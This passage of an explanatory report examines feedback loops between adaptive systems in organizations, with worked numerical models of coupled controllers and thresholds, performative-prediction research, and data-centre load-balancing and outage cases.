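# Feedback Loops Between Adaptive AI Systems in Organizations

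## What adaptive systems are and how they can affect each other

One program spreads traffic over a set of servers and sends less to those that respond slowly, while another saves electricity by lowering the processor speed of lightly loaded servers. Each program meets its target when engineers test it alone, but if both adjust at the same intervals, their corrections can compound and make the servers alternate between idle and overloaded.

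*Icebergs in the Clouds* (Ford, 2012) uses a hypothetical case to illustrate a risk of cloud computing. Company A runs a program that distributes traffic among servers. Company B owns the servers and runs a program that manages their power use, which A does not know exists. When a server gets slow, A's program moves traffic away from it over the next minute, while B's program raises its processor speed. The server gets two corrections when one would have been enough. At the next adjustment, it appears fast and nearly idle, so A's program sends traffic back just as B's program slows the processor again.

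An *adaptive system* changes its own settings or behaviour in response to data. Organizations run many of them, including fraud screens, hospital risk models, pricing programs and, more recently, agents built on language models. The simplest adapt by rule, using a fixed formula written by an engineer to adjust a setting whenever a reading changes. *Feedback and Time are Essential for the Optimal Control of Computing Systems* (2015) claims that every computing system uses feedback in some form to keep its performance at a given level, so adaptation by rule is not new or unique to AI.

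Other systems adapt by *retraining*, which means fitting a model again on newer data. That data may already carry the effects of models in use, including the one being retrained. A language-model agent can also adapt through memory. The model's internal numbers, set during training, stay the same, but notes the agent saved earlier or messages from other programs enter the text it works from and change its behaviour. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a report from the Cooperative AI Foundation, points out that such changes can be even faster than changes through training.

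Many adaptive systems act when a score exceeds a *threshold*, for example by flagging a payment, rejecting a claim or starting another server. *Threshold adaptation* is the automatic adjustment of that threshold, usually to hold some rate at a target, such as 2% of payments flagged. These adjustments mostly rely on *proxy measures*, quantities that a system measures in place of what its owners care about. In Ford's case, response time is a proxy for workload, and a poor one once another program is changing the processor speed.

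The *intended design* is the behaviour that the owners specified or approved, for one system or for the whole. *Operational drift* is a gradual change in a system's behaviour away from that design during use. Drift does not require a fault. For example, a cut-off might move slightly every night to keep the share of payments flagged at 2%. It works as specified each night, but after a year it may be stopping payments that the people who approved it would have let through.

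### Chains, self-loops and loops between systems

A *feedback loop* is a closed chain of effects in which a system's output later returns as part of its input. A *balancing loop* shrinks a deviation, as a thermostat does with room temperature. A *reinforcing loop* enlarges one, as when a microphone picks up sound from its own loudspeaker. The *loop gain* is the factor by which one trip round the loop multiplies a deviation. In a simple loop, it determines whether the deviation shrinks or grows, and how fast. *Coupling* is any path by which one system's behaviour changes what another measures, learns from or acts on. Ford's programs each run a balancing loop, but the coupling through the server's speed and workload can turn the pair into a reinforcing loop.

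People often use the word "feedback" for things that are not loops, or that are loops of a simpler kind. For example, an error can pass down a chain without forming a loop. A model misreads an invoice, an accounting program books the wrong amount, and a forecasting program then predicts the wrong cash balance. The damage may be large, but nothing the forecasting program does changes how the first model reads the next invoice. Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025), in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, describe similar chains on a larger scale, where a minor defect in a foundation model (a general model on which many applications are built) spreads to the settings that use it.

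A self-loop is different because the model's own output comes back to it. One model is enough to form a self-loop if the public responds to its output. Kolt and colleagues give the example of programs that predict house prices. Buyers and sellers take the predictions into account, which changes actual prices, and those prices feed later predictions. Researchers call it performative prediction when a prediction that supports a decision changes the outcome it was meant to predict.

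In a loop between systems, one system's output changes another's input, and the second system's response changes the first's input. If two firms' programs predict house prices using data from the same market, each program's predictions come to depend on the other's, and the self-loop becomes a loop between systems. The line between cascading effects and loops is easy to miss. Kolt and colleagues list a power outage that takes down the internet, which then causes further power outages, as a cascading effect. By the definitions used here it is a loop, since the damage returns to where it began.

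One way to distinguish chains, self-loops and loops between systems is to imagine holding one system's output constant and consider what would happen to the others. In the invoice chain, freezing the forecasting program's output would change nothing upstream. A model in a self-loop would keep influencing its own data even if every other program in the organization were frozen. But in Ford's data centre, a constant processor speed would give the traffic program a stable reading, and the swings that the two programs produce together would stop. The rest of this report is about loops between systems and discusses chains and self-loops only where they form part of one.

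The owner of a model can look for a self-loop in that model's records, but when a loop runs through two systems, each system's records show only half of it.

### From emergent misbehaviour to hidden feedback loops

Concern about such interactions predates machine learning's spread through business. Mogul (2006), in *Emergent (mis)behavior vs. complex software systems*, observed that complex systems often behave in ways that are hard to predict from the behaviour of their components, and expected more unwanted behaviour of this kind as software grew and became more interconnected. He asked for research into its causes, and for tools to anticipate, detect, diagnose and mitigate it. (Whether "emergent" is the right word remains in dispute.)

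Mogul's examples came from lower-level computing systems than fraud screens or hospital models. Rushby's *On Emergent Misbehavior*, a set of slides from the research institute SRI International, describes them as mostly operating-system and network cases in which performance or fairness got worse but nothing failed outright. In one example, routers, the devices that direct traffic across a network, can become synchronized through the messages they exchange and overload the network together, even though each one is working correctly.

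The evidence in Mogul's paper is thin. Gomez (2009), in *11/3 Reviews*, a set of student reviews from a course at Brown University, complained that the paper makes its case only through anecdotes and has no experiment to reproduce. Even well-known anecdotes can be wrongly explained. Another review in the same set lists London's Millennium Footbridge among Mogul's examples. The familiar account is that walkers fell into step and so made the bridge sway. *Emergence of the London Millennium Bridge instability without synchronisation* (Belykh, Bocian and colleagues, 2021) argues from observations and models for a different reinforcing loop, in which walkers who were out of step could already feed the sway, and the sway then made their steps more coherent.

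Sculley, Holt and colleagues at Google brought the concern to machine learning in *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (2015), which describes the maintenance costs that build up when engineers deploy learned models quickly. The paper distinguishes direct feedback loops from hidden ones. In a direct loop, a model influences the selection of its own future training data, which makes it a self-loop. Owners can weaken the loop by having the model act at random some of the time or by shielding part of the data from its influence. A *holdout* is a set of cases that a system deliberately leaves untouched so that its effect can be measured against them.

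They call a feedback loop hidden when two systems influence each other indirectly through the world. Their first example is a web page on which one system selects products and another selects related reviews. If engineers improve the product selector, visitors click on different products, and their interest in particular reviews changes too. The review selector learns from those clicks and shows different reviews, which in turn affects which products visitors click on. The systems affect each other through visitors' behavior, so neither has to read data from the other.

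In the second example, two investment companies each run a stock-prediction model. An improvement or a bug in one model changes how that company trades, which may influence the other company's bidding and buying even if the two share no code, data or contract. This form of the problem is the hardest to investigate because neither company can inspect the other's model.

Sculley and colleagues also describe more ordinary ways that systems can become coupled. One team logs its model's predictions, and another team starts using them as an input without telling anyone. The first team then cannot change its model without changing the second team's system, and if the second system's effects reach the first model, the two form a hidden feedback loop. Thresholds set by hand can also cause problems, because they may no longer suit a model after it has learned from new data, and updating many of them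 by hand is slow and error-prone. One remedy they mention is to learn the thresholds automatically from held-out data. This is sensible for a single model, but it adds another setting that changes without human intervention.

The paper bases these warnings on experience. It reports no measurements of how common hidden loops are or how much harm they do, and it presents the web page and the two investment companies as examples of what may happen. It also says that loops are harder to detect when they work gradually, as they may when teams update their models infrequently. This is a plausible reason why records of such loops might be scarce, but it isn't evidence that the loops exist.

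### Instability among systems that adapt to each other

In a more general account of what can go wrong, Hammond and colleagues treat a group of interacting agents as a dynamical system, a set of equations that determine how certain quantities change over time. When the agents are non-adaptive, their actions and the state of their surroundings change, but their strategies stay fixed. Adaptive agents also change their strategies, in ways determined by learning methods and settings such as the learning rate. This definition is narrower than the one given above and would probably exclude Ford's two programs, which each follow a fixed rule. The wider definition is more useful for organizations because a fixed rule that moves a cut-off every night can take part in the same loops as a model that retrains.

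In their account, a feedback loop can amplify or dampen a system's behaviour. Their main historical example is the flash crash of May 6, 2010, when the US stock market lost about $1 trillion in 15 minutes. High-frequency trading programs were active throughout. Later studies concluded that these programs did not cause the crash but contributed to it by exploiting temporary imbalances in the market. The example supports the claim that feedback can amplify a system's behaviour so fast that people can hardly react in time, but it doesn't show that trading programs will start a crash by themselves.

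Interactions between adaptive systems can lead to cycling strategies as well as runaway growth. Q-learning is a standard method by which a program learns from trial and error how much each action is worth. Under modest conditions, a program using it alone will settle on the best policy, but several programs with partly conflicting interests may cycle and never settle. Hammond and colleagues cite a finding by Paes Leme and colleagues about automatic bidding in second-price auctions. The winner of such an auction pays the second-highest bid, and designers chose this rule because it makes honest bidding the best strategy. When bidding programs adapt to one another, however, the bids can fail to converge to what the bidders think the goods are worth.

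Adaptive systems can also behave chaotically, meaning that tiny differences at the start lead to very different paths, so their behavior can't be predicted far ahead. In some theoretical settings, chaos becomes the norm as the number of learning agents grows. Groups of systems can also undergo phase transitions, where a small change, such as one more agent or a slightly different rate of experimentation, abruptly alters how the whole group behaves. Finally, as each system adapts, it can change the conditions in which the others learned. This is called distributional shift, and it seems the most immediately relevant of these effects for models that retrain inside an organization, because it doesn't depend on unusual mathematical conditions. For example, a model trained on last year's cases may be applied to cases that another model has since altered.

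Most of the research behind this account concerns small, abstract games with simple learning methods, as Hammond and colleagues acknowledge. In 2025 they knew of no chaotic dynamics in frontier AI systems. One of the few examples with large models they could cite was a visual demonstration in which an image-reading model and an image-drawing model passed their outputs back and forth. Whether the result stayed stable depended on the first input. The theory establishes that adaptation can destabilize a group whose members would each be stable alone, but abstract games cannot show how often this happens among the systems that companies and hospitals run.

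### Why the organization matters

A loop between systems can persist because of how an organization divides its work. Suppose that different teams run the product selector and the review selector on the web page in Sculley and colleagues' example. Each team tracks its own target on a dashboard, perhaps clicks on products for one and clicks on reviews for the other. If the two systems together push visitors towards products they later return, both dashboards can show good results for months, while the returns appear in the accounts of a third department, which runs neither model.

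Problems can arise in this arrangement even when no one is careless. The engineers in Ford's example pick similar timings independently, and neither group has any reason to ask about the other's. Sculley and colleagues point out that when one group owns a signal and another owns the model that uses it, the signal can change at any time, and even an improvement can do damage. If a model has learned to compensate for a badly calibrated input, correcting that input without notice makes the model's predictions wrong.

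*Looking back and forward* (2024), a review of software engineering for groups of independently run systems, says a self-adaptive system is critically limited because it has information only about itself and none about its interactions with others. It also reports that some interaction problems may appear only after long operation, well after pre-launch tests. *Large-scale Complex IT Systems* (2011) observed that methods for building technical systems generally place human, social and organizational issues outside the system boundary. In the web-page example, that boundary would exclude the division of work between the two teams, and that division is why nobody is looking at the returns.

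Testing each system more thoroughly would not solve this problem. Rushby explains why with an example in which engineers verify that components A and B together have one required property, and that A and C together have another. But some behaviour of C affects how A and B interact, so the first property fails even though all three components are behaving correctly. Rushby says this is why the US Federal Aviation Administration certifies only complete airplanes and engines. To check its web page in a similar way, a company would have to put someone in charge of the whole page, with access to both teams' data and the authority to change either model.

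## How two adaptive thresholds move each other: a worked model

Two invented examples with small numbers show how systems that work on their own can fail when combined. In one, two controllers turn a small error into growing swings. In the other, a detector and a reviewer each follow a sensible rule, but within 20 rounds the detector flags nothing.

### Two controllers that correct the same gap

Suppose a company wants to keep some quantity, such as the load on a group of servers, at a target level. Once per round, a program measures the gap between the actual level and the target, then overcorrects slightly by removing 120% of it. A gap of 10 becomes -2, so the load is now slightly too low. The next correction leaves a gap of 0.4, and the one after that leaves less than 0.1. An engineer who tested this program would probably approve it.

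Another team then installs a second program that corrects the same quantity in the same way. Both programs read the gap of 10, and each makes a correction of 12. The total correction is 24, so the gap becomes -14. The first program still works exactly as it did in the test, but as both programs keep correcting, the gap becomes 19.6, then -27.4, then 38.4.

The loop gain accounts for the difference. A program that removes 120% of a gap leaves -20% of it, so one trip round the loop multiplies the deviation by -0.2. Two programs together remove 240%, which leaves -140%, a loop gain of -1.4. The minus sign means that the deviation changes sides every round. Whether it dies out depends on the size of the factor: below 1 it shrinks, and above 1 it grows. At exactly -1, which two programs with corrections of 100% each would produce, the gap alternates between 10 and -10 forever. A positive gain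 above 1 gives growth in one direction, as in the case of two booksellers' programs that kept raising their prices in response to each other. (Control engineers often use "loop gain" for the strength of the correction itself, which would be 1.2 or 2.4 here.)

For any number of such programs, the loop gain is 1 minus the sum of their correction shares, so the gap dies out only while the shares total less than 200%. A team that tests its program alone can use most of that total without noticing. If one program corrects 120% of the gap, the others together must correct less than 80%. Combining programs can also slow convergence when each corrects less than the full gap. One program that corrects 90% leaves a tenth of the gap after one round, but two such programs have a loop gain of -0.8 and need about ten rounds to reduce the gap that much.

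The timing of the corrections matters as much as their strength. If the two 120% programs took turns, with the second measuring the gap after the first had corrected it, each would multiply the gap by -0.2, leaving 4% of it after both had acted. The problem arises when both programs act on the same reading, as Ford's traffic and power programs did.

### A detector and a reviewer with a quota

Suppose a company scores every case it handles, such as a payment or a claim, from 0 to 1, with higher scores for more suspicious cases. The scores are spread evenly, so 20% of cases score above 0.80 and 4% score above 0.96. A detector flags every case that scores above a threshold *t*. A second program, the reviewer, examines the flagged cases and confirms some as real problems.

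The detector's owners want 25% of its flags to be confirmed, since a lower share would suggest too many false alarms. After each round, the detector adjusts its threshold by a fixed rule:

new *t* = *t* + 0.2 × (0.25 - confirmed share)

If the reviewer confirms less than 25% of the flags, *t* rises and the detector becomes more selective, while a higher share makes *t* fall. The confirmed share is a good proxy for the quality of the flags as long as the reviewer's standard stays the same.

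Suppose the detector's threshold *t* starts at 0.80 and the reviewer confirms every flagged case that scores above 0.96. The detector flags 20% of all cases and the reviewer confirms 4%, so the confirmed share of flags is 20%. The detector then raises *t* to 0.81 and flags 19% of cases. The reviewer still confirms 4%, so the share rises to 21%. The steps get smaller as the share approaches its target of 25%, and *t* settles at 0.84. Near that point the loop gain is about 0.69, so each round removes roughly a third of the remaining distance.

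But suppose the reviewer also adapts. Its owners once found that about one flag in five was a real problem, so they programmed it to confirm the top 20% of the flags it receives. When *t* is 0.80, this quota gives a cut-off of 0.96, so a test on the first day could not distinguish it from a fixed standard. When *t* rises to 0.81, the reviewer's cut-off rises to 0.962 and the confirmed share stays at 20%. The detector raises *t* by another 0.01, and the share is still 20%, as it would be at any threshold.

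For a company with 10,000 cases per round, the numbers develop as follows:

| Round | Detector's threshold | Reviewer's cut-off | Cases flagged | Share of flags confirmed | Cases confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.96 | 2,000 | 20% | 400 |
| 5 | 0.85 | 0.97 | 1,500 | 20% | 300 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.98 | 1,000 | 20% | 200 |
| 15 | 0.95 | 0.99 | 500 | 20% | 100 |
| 19 | 0.99 | 0.998 | 100 | 20% | 20 |
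| 20 | 1.00 | none | 0 | none | 0 |

The quota has raised the detector's loop gain from 0.69 to exactly 1. Because *t* rises by 0.01 whatever its current value, a deviation neither shrinks nor grows, so the detector's balancing loop no longer corrects it. The gap of 5 percentage points between the share and its target raises the threshold at a constant rate.

The detector team's dashboard shows a confirmed share of 20% in every round, against a target of 25%. The detector still looks slightly too lax, and the number of flags is falling, as it should when a detector becomes more selective. The reviewer team's dashboard shows that the reviewer meets its quota every time and has less and less work. The problem is that the share of all cases that end up confirmed halves from 4% to 2% in ten rounds. To see this, someone would have to divide the number of cases the reviewer confirms by the number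 the detector receives.

Investigating individual cases would also suggest the wrong cause at first. For the first 16 rounds, the detector still flags every case that scores above 0.96, but the reviewer rejects more and more of them because its cut-off has moved up. Anyone who traces a missed case from that period will find that the detector flagged it and the reviewer rejected it, even though the detector's rule drives the movement.

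In a self-loop, a system's measured performance can improve while its data get worse. *A Mathematical Model of the Hidden Feedback Loop Effect* (Veprikov, Afanasyev and Khritankov, 2024) models a single system whose predictions mix into the data it later learns from. In one outcome the paper derives, the system's measured errors shrink towards zero because it increasingly predicts its own earlier predictions.

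The quota determines which way the threshold *t* drifts in the invented company. With a quota of 30%, the confirmed share is always above the target, so the detector lowers *t* by 0.01 per round. After ten rounds *t* is 0.70 and the reviewer confirms 9% of all cases, up from 6% at the start. After 80 rounds the detector flags everything. With a quota of 25%, *t* does not change. If the two teams never compare the quota with the target, they can therefore end up checking nobody or everybody, depending on which percentage is larger.

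Holding the reviewer's standard fixed stops the drift but doesn't necessarily undo it. Suppose the owners notice the problem after ten rounds. If they return the reviewer's cut-off to 0.96, the confirmed share jumps to 40%, and *t* falls back towards 0.84. If they freeze the cut-off at its current 0.98, *t* settles at 0.92 and the company keeps confirming 2% of cases, but both dashboards look healthy with either cut-off.

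### Several models that predict the same outcome

The invented programs follow fixed rules, but published theory covers systems that learn, in which each model's predictions shift the outcome that all the models predict. *Multi-agent Performative Prediction* (Piliouras and Yu, 2022) introduced a version with a simple structure. Several companies, for instance hedge funds that predict a price, each fit a linear model to the same data. Each model gives every input feature a weight, and the weights can't be negative and must add up to 1. The outcome depends on the features, but every company's model also shifts it, in proportion to an influence number that might stand for a fund's capital. The sum of these numbers is the *collective influence*, *L*. In each round, every company measures its errors on the data that all the models have affected, and moves its weights in the direction that would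 have reduced those errors. The learning rate sets how far the weights move.

In their equations the influence is negative, meaning that when the models give a feature more weight, the outcome comes to depend on it less. Fybish and Susnjak (2025), in *When Predictions Shape Reality*, a review of the field, call such a loop self-negating. Their example is a hospital that predicts a patient's readmission and prevents it with a follow-up. In a self-fulfilling loop, the prediction helps to cause the outcome, as when a bank predicts a default and charges a higher interest rate, which makes the borrower default. A self-negating loop is not necessarily safer, since the two controllers also opposed every deviation and still overshot.

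A set of models is stable in this theory if each model has the lowest possible error on the data that all of them jointly produce. Piliouras and Yu show that, under a mild condition on the features, exactly one stable set exists, and that it also gives the lowest total error. However, the survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) notes that the stable and best sets coincide only under certain conditions, including some on the form of the models' influence.

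Their convergence result holds the influence numbers fixed. If the companies' learning rates are small enough and not too unequal, their models reach the stable point from almost any start, subject to some technical conditions. The chaos result instead fixes a common learning rate and raises the influence. With two features that meet a further condition on how they relate, there is a limit for *L* beyond which the system is chaotic in the precise sense that it has an infinite set of starting points from which any two paths keep coming arbitrarily close and then separating again. One company with enough influence can push *L* past this limit. Since *L* is a sum, many companies of modest influence can also do so together, and however slowly they learn, adding enough companies will have the same effect.

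In the paper's simulation, the first feature has a weight of 0.7 at the stable point. With a learning rate of 0.05 and *L* at 14, the weight never settles there. Under the paper's formula, a weight that starts at 0.20 goes to 1.00, then 0.84, 0.39 and 0.98. The chaotic pattern persisted when the models estimated their errors from samples of data, as real models do.

The paper does not calculate the loop gain near the stable point, but the same formula gives it. At this learning rate, the gain is 1 - 0.21 × (1 + *L*). If every company has an influence of 1, a single company has a gain of 0.58 and settles smoothly. With eight companies, the gain is -0.89, so their models swing from side to side but still settle. With nine, the gain is -1.1 and the models no longer settle, though full chaos requires a larger *L*. As with the two controllers, the total correction has become too large even though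 each company learns as cautiously as before.

The proof of chaos is narrower than its conclusion may suggest. It assumes that all the companies start from identical models, which then change in identical ways. It also shows only that some starting points lead to chaos, not that a typical one does. Piliouras and Yu leave open whether the same limit appears with other learning methods or other forms of influence.

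#### When some models matter more than others

Systems in an organization rarely affect each other equally. In *The Reflexivity Threshold*, Mahrous and Di Pietro (2026) extend loop gain to a network of models that retrain fully in every round. They build a matrix in which each entry is the most that a change in one model can move the next version of another. The matrix's *spectral radius* measures how much the network as a whole amplifies a disturbance that keeps passing through it. If the spectral radius is below 1, repeated retraining brings the network to the same stable state wherever it starts.

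Suppose, as an invented example, that a change of 1 in either of two models moves the next version of both by 0.6. Alone, each model has a gain of 0.6 and settles. Together they have a spectral radius of 1.2, which is above 1, so they do not settle. A strong influence in one direction may still be harmless if the influence in the other direction is weak. If a change in model A moves model B three times as far, but a change in B moves A only a tenth as far, and neither affects itself, a disturbance returns to A at 30% of its original size and fades.

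Earlier work often combined all the influences into one number, which lost this structure. In a ring of four models where each moves only the next one, by a factor of 0.8, an older test gives 1.6, which is too high to guarantee stability. The models do converge, because the spectral radius is 0.8, which is below 1.

A spectral radius above 1 is a warning sign, but the system may still settle. Mahrous and Di Pietro construct particular systems above 1 in which any method that relies on each model's local information keeps accumulating losses over a limited period. The matrix contains upper limits on the effects and ignores their direction, so two influences that cancel out count as if they added up.

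#### A guarantee about averages

*The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) reaches a more reassuring result. It uses a simple self-loop from earlier work, in which a model predicts a number between 0 and 1. If the prediction is above one half, the outcome is 0, and otherwise it is 1. A model that retrains only on the latest outcome will predict 0, 1, 0, 1 without end, and no single prediction is stable. Outcomes can jump like this wherever a cut-off triggers an action. In Wisconsin public schools, for example, the likelihood of graduation jumped at the score below which students received extra help.

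If the model instead retrains on everything it has seen, it predicts 0, 1, 0.5, 0.67, 0.5, 0.6, and closes in on 0.5. Farina and Perdomo prove more generally that any *no-regret* method, meaning one whose average loss eventually becomes no worse than that of the best fixed model in hindsight, produces a stable mixture of models. A mixture is stable if no single alternative would have done better on the data that the whole sequence of models produced. The result holds however strongly the predictions affect the outcomes, with several models at once, and when the data depend on the entire history of past models. They argue that this explains why common learning methods prevent runaway loops.

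The guarantee applies to the mixture, so individual models can keep moving. For example, in the chaotic simulation with a stable weight of 0.7, the weight averages within 0.05 of that value over the first dozen rounds, while single rounds land at 0.39 or 1.00. A fund that trades on each round's model is exposed to those swings. Stability means only that the models fit the data they helped to create, not that their owners would like the result. The theorem doesn't cover the detector in the worked example, because the detector holds a rate at a target instead of minimizing a loss.

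### An adaptive tutor and a biased grader

*Algorithmic drift in generative adaptive learning* (Kamalov, Sulieman and colleagues, 2026) calculates a threshold for a more specific arrangement, in which an adaptive tutor estimates a student's ability and chooses questions to match, and a language model grades the written answers. The grader wrongly rejects a small share of correct answers from students whose English is non-standard. The tutor then lowers its estimate of their ability and chooses easier questions, and the students learn less from them.

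Strictly speaking, this is the tutor's self-loop through the student, because the grader's error rate is fixed and the grader is therefore not adaptive. The case still matters for coupled systems because the tutor gets all its information about the student from the grader, a separate program whose owners may consider an error rate of a few percent acceptable.

The tutor chooses questions that the student should get right half the time. In the simplified version of the model, students learn only if a question's difficulty is within 0.12 of their ability, on a scale from 0 to 1, and otherwise they slowly forget. With the settings used, a student correctly answers about 52.1% of questions that are 0.12 too easy. If the grader rejects 2% of correct answers, the tutor records a 50% success rate when the true rate is 51%. The questions are slightly too easy, but the student keeps learning. If the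 grader rejects 4%, the true rate is about 52.1% when the tutor records 50%, so the questions are at the edge of the range in which the student learns. Above this threshold, the student's ability declines for as long as the tutor continues.

The 4% figure depends heavily on the assumption that a student's chance of success changes little with a question's difficulty. If it changed about three times as much, the same calculation would give a threshold of roughly 11%.

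Kamalov and colleagues then simulated 10,000 students over 100 steps. A fifth of the students were in the affected group, and both groups started with the same average ability. The simulation uses a smoother rule, in which learning fades gradually as questions become unsuitable, and this moves the computed threshold to about 8.2%. Unaffected students finished with an average ability of 0.922. The affected group finished 0.006 lower with a grader error rate of 1%, 0.037 lower at 5%, 0.089 lower at 10% and 0.147 lower at 15%. The gap widens faster as the error rate rises, but there is no sudden collapse at a particular rate. The paper is inconsistent about whether its 5% baseline is above the threshold, because it is above the threshold under the strict learning rule but below it under the smooth rule.

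The errors distorted the tutor's records more than they reduced students' learning. At an error rate of 5%, affected students ended with a true average ability of 0.884, but the tutor estimated it at 0.593. Part of this gap is ordinary lag, since the tutor also underestimated the other group, estimating 0.682 when the true average was 0.922. When the researchers replaced the tutor's simple estimator with a neural network, the difference in learning between the groups disappeared at 5% and emerged only at around 15%. The network still underestimated the affected students relative to the others at every error rate tested. A better estimator can therefore raise the error rate at which learning is harmed, but the records are already wrong at lower rates.

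The evidence that real graders behave this way is slight. The researchers gave three small open-weight models 40 correct answers, each in standard English and in a version with typical second-language errors. One model rejected two of the second-language answers but accepted their standard versions, and the other two models rejected none. The baseline of 5% comes from those two answers out of 40, and the difference is not statistically significant (p = 0.5). The same model's confidence was lower on 95% of the second-language answers, which is better evidence of a bias, though most of those answers still passed. Kamalov and colleagues say that nobody has yet shown the loop operating on a deployed platform.

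### Delay, noise and human intervention

The worked examples assume that each program sees the effect of its last correction before it makes the next one. In organizations, measurements often arrive late, and the delay alone can make the swings grow. If the single program that removes 120% of a gap acts on the reading from one round earlier, the gap over successive rounds is 10, 10, -2, -14, -11.6, 5.2 and 19.1, and the swings keep growing. With a delay of one round, the correction has to stay below 100% for the gap to close, compared with 200% without the delay. Growing swings therefore don't prove that a second system is involved.

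The effect of noise depends on the loop gain. When the gain is well below 1, random errors fade like any other deviation. At a gain of 1, each error stays in the system and later ones add to it. If the reviewer's quota averaged 25% but varied a little from round to round, the threshold would wander, and the detector's owners could easily mistake the movement for a change in the cases.

The gap in the first example grows forever, but a server's load can't fall below zero or exceed its capacity, so real controllers would end up swinging the servers between idle and overloaded. The weights in the hedge-fund model also have limits, which is why they jump around instead of growing forever.

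Human intervention is probably the largest omission. The tutor simulation has no teachers, who might notice that a capable student was getting easy questions. In the invented company, a manager might well ask why the number of flags had halved. Shorter rounds make this more likely. If the detector adjusts every night, the halving takes ten days and will show up on a monthly chart. If it adjusts every quarter, the halving takes two and a half years, and each new manager may take the current number of flags as normal. People can also strengthen the loop. A manager who sees the reviewer's workload fall may cut its budget and lower its quota from 20% to 15%, which would double the speed at which the detector's threshold rises.

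## Data centres: load balancing, load shedding and automatic failover

The programs that manage traffic in data centres adapt by rule and mostly do not learn, but engineers have documented how they affect each other in more detail than for any other adaptive systems inside single organizations. One reason is that cloud companies have to explain large failures to their customers. AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing division, promises a public summary after its most serious failures and keeps each summary available for at least five years. The public record therefore overrepresents large failures, and a feedback loop that an engineer notices and fixes quickly probably does not appear in it.

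A *load balancer* distributes requests among servers or regions. *Load shedding* rejects some requests when servers are nearly full, so the rest still get an answer. *Autoscaling* adds servers when the existing ones are busy and removes them when they are idle. *Failover* moves traffic away from equipment that fails an automatic health check. *Managing Load*, a chapter of Google's *Site Reliability Workbook*, points out that balancing, shedding and autoscaling share the goal of evening out the load and keeping it steady. But engineers often install and configure them separately, so they seem independent.

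### A load balancer that keeps filling a full region

The chapter illustrates the danger with Dressy, a fictional company that sells dresses through an app. The app runs in three regions of equal size, A, B and C. The load balancer estimates how full each region is from its servers' processor use. The engineers have recently enabled load shedding, so a server whose processor use reaches a certain threshold returns an error to new requests instead of processing them.

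At the start of the day, each region receives 90 requests per second. Traffic rises from 10:46 a.m. as shoppers look for bargains, and at 11:00 region A reaches 120 requests per second, slightly before B and C. Its servers hit the shedding threshold first and reject 10% of requests, then 20%, then 50%. By 11:10, region A is receiving 400 requests per second, while B and C have dropped to 40 each. The load balancer keeps this split. Most requests to region A now fail, and customers start to complain.

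This happened because a server needs far less processor time to reject a request than to process it. As region A rejected more requests, it handled more requests with the same total processor use, so its processor use per request fell. The load balancer counted rejected and completed requests alike, so it calculated that region A had become more efficient and had room for more traffic. The extra traffic led to more rejections, which lowered processor use per request further. Eventually, processor use per request in A was a tenth of that in B or C, and the load balancer calculated that all three regions were equally full.

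Google made up these figures for teaching and they are not fully consistent, so only the direction of each change matters. Processor use per request is a reasonable proxy for the work of serving a customer as long as servers process every request they receive. With load shedding, it stopped being one because the servers rejected some requests. Each tool's own balancing loop still worked correctly, since shedding protected the servers and the load balancer equalized its measure of fullness, but the coupling between them created a reinforcing loop. If the engineers had switched shedding off, region A's processor use would have risen with its traffic, and the load balancer would have sent the extra requests to B and C.

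Dressy's traffic moves in one direction and stays there, whereas the traffic in Ford's example swings back and forth. This makes the loop harder to recognize, because a steady split looks deliberate.

The chapter's remedy is to count every error as 120% processor use, though any number above 100 would work. A region that returns many errors then looks overloaded, so the load balancer sends requests elsewhere. Both tools keep their original rules, and only the proxy changes. This works for Dressy because B and C have spare capacity. If all three regions were full, moving traffic between them would not help, and the company would need more servers.

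### What autoscaling adds

Autoscaling can form a reinforcing loop with a load balancer even if both have accurate data. To keep response times short, the load balancer sends requests to the nearest location with free capacity. The autoscaler adds servers there because the location is busy, and the load balancer then sends more traffic to fill the new capacity. If most customers live nearby, nearly all the servers may end up in one place. Customers get fast service and the company pays for few idle machines, but if that location fails, the small remaining ones have to take over. Since new servers take time to start, Google recommends keeping a minimum number of servers in every location.

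Load shedding can also prevent autoscaling from starting. Suppose that servers shed requests at 70% processor use and the autoscaler adds servers at 80%. Shedding then holds processor use below 80%, so the autoscaler adds no servers and the company keeps rejecting requests that extra servers could have handled. Google advises setting the thresholds so that autoscaling starts before load shedding.

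In a third arrangement, the servers depend on another service, such as a database. If the database slows down, requests back up on the servers. The autoscaler responds by adding servers, which send the database even more requests and may stop it from recovering. A cap on the number of servers keeps this loop from growing indefinitely.

An autoscaler can also run away without being part of a loop between systems. The chapter describes a new software version with a bug that uses processor time without doing any work. Every new server runs the same bug, so average processor use never falls, and the autoscaler keeps adding servers until it has used up the company's whole allowance. This is a balancing loop that no longer affects the quantity it is supposed to control.

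Google describes a real case, the mobile game Pokémon GO, which Niantic launched in 2016. Niantic had tested its software at five times its most optimistic traffic estimate, but actual traffic was nearly 50 times the estimate. When Niantic moved the game to Google's global load balancer, both companies discovered that demand was 200% higher than they had observed. Niantic's servers became so slow that requests timed out. The load balancer resent some of these requests, and players' phones also retried failed ones. Whenever a shared server restarted and returned many quick errors, thousands of phones retried at almost the same moment, causing spikes that reached 20 times the previous global peak.

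Real demand started this overload, and retries made it much worse. The retries also slowed Google's front-end machines, which cut the load balancer's worldwide capacity by about half and affected other customers. To recover, engineers moved the game's traffic to a separate group of machines, enlarged that group and limited how much traffic it accepted. Niantic later changed the app so that phones waited for increasingly long, partly random intervals before retrying.

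### The AWS outage of October 2025

A larger failure in AWS's Northern Virginia region lasted from 11:48 p.m. Pacific time on October 19, 2025, until 2:20 p.m. the next day. It affected much more than Amazon's own services, and heise online's *AWS Outage* reported that it disabled the messenger Signal for hours. *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption in the Northern Virginia (US-EAST-1) Region* is AWS's own account, but it gives enough detail to distinguish the feedback loops from the ordinary faults.

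#### Address-record updaters: a software fault

The outage started in the programs that maintain the address records for DynamoDB, a database that many other AWS services rely on. One program, the Planner, regularly writes a plan listing the load balancers that should receive the database's traffic. Three copies of another program, the Enactor, apply these plans independently, so updates continue if one copy fails. Before applying a plan, an Enactor checks once that it is newer than the one in force.

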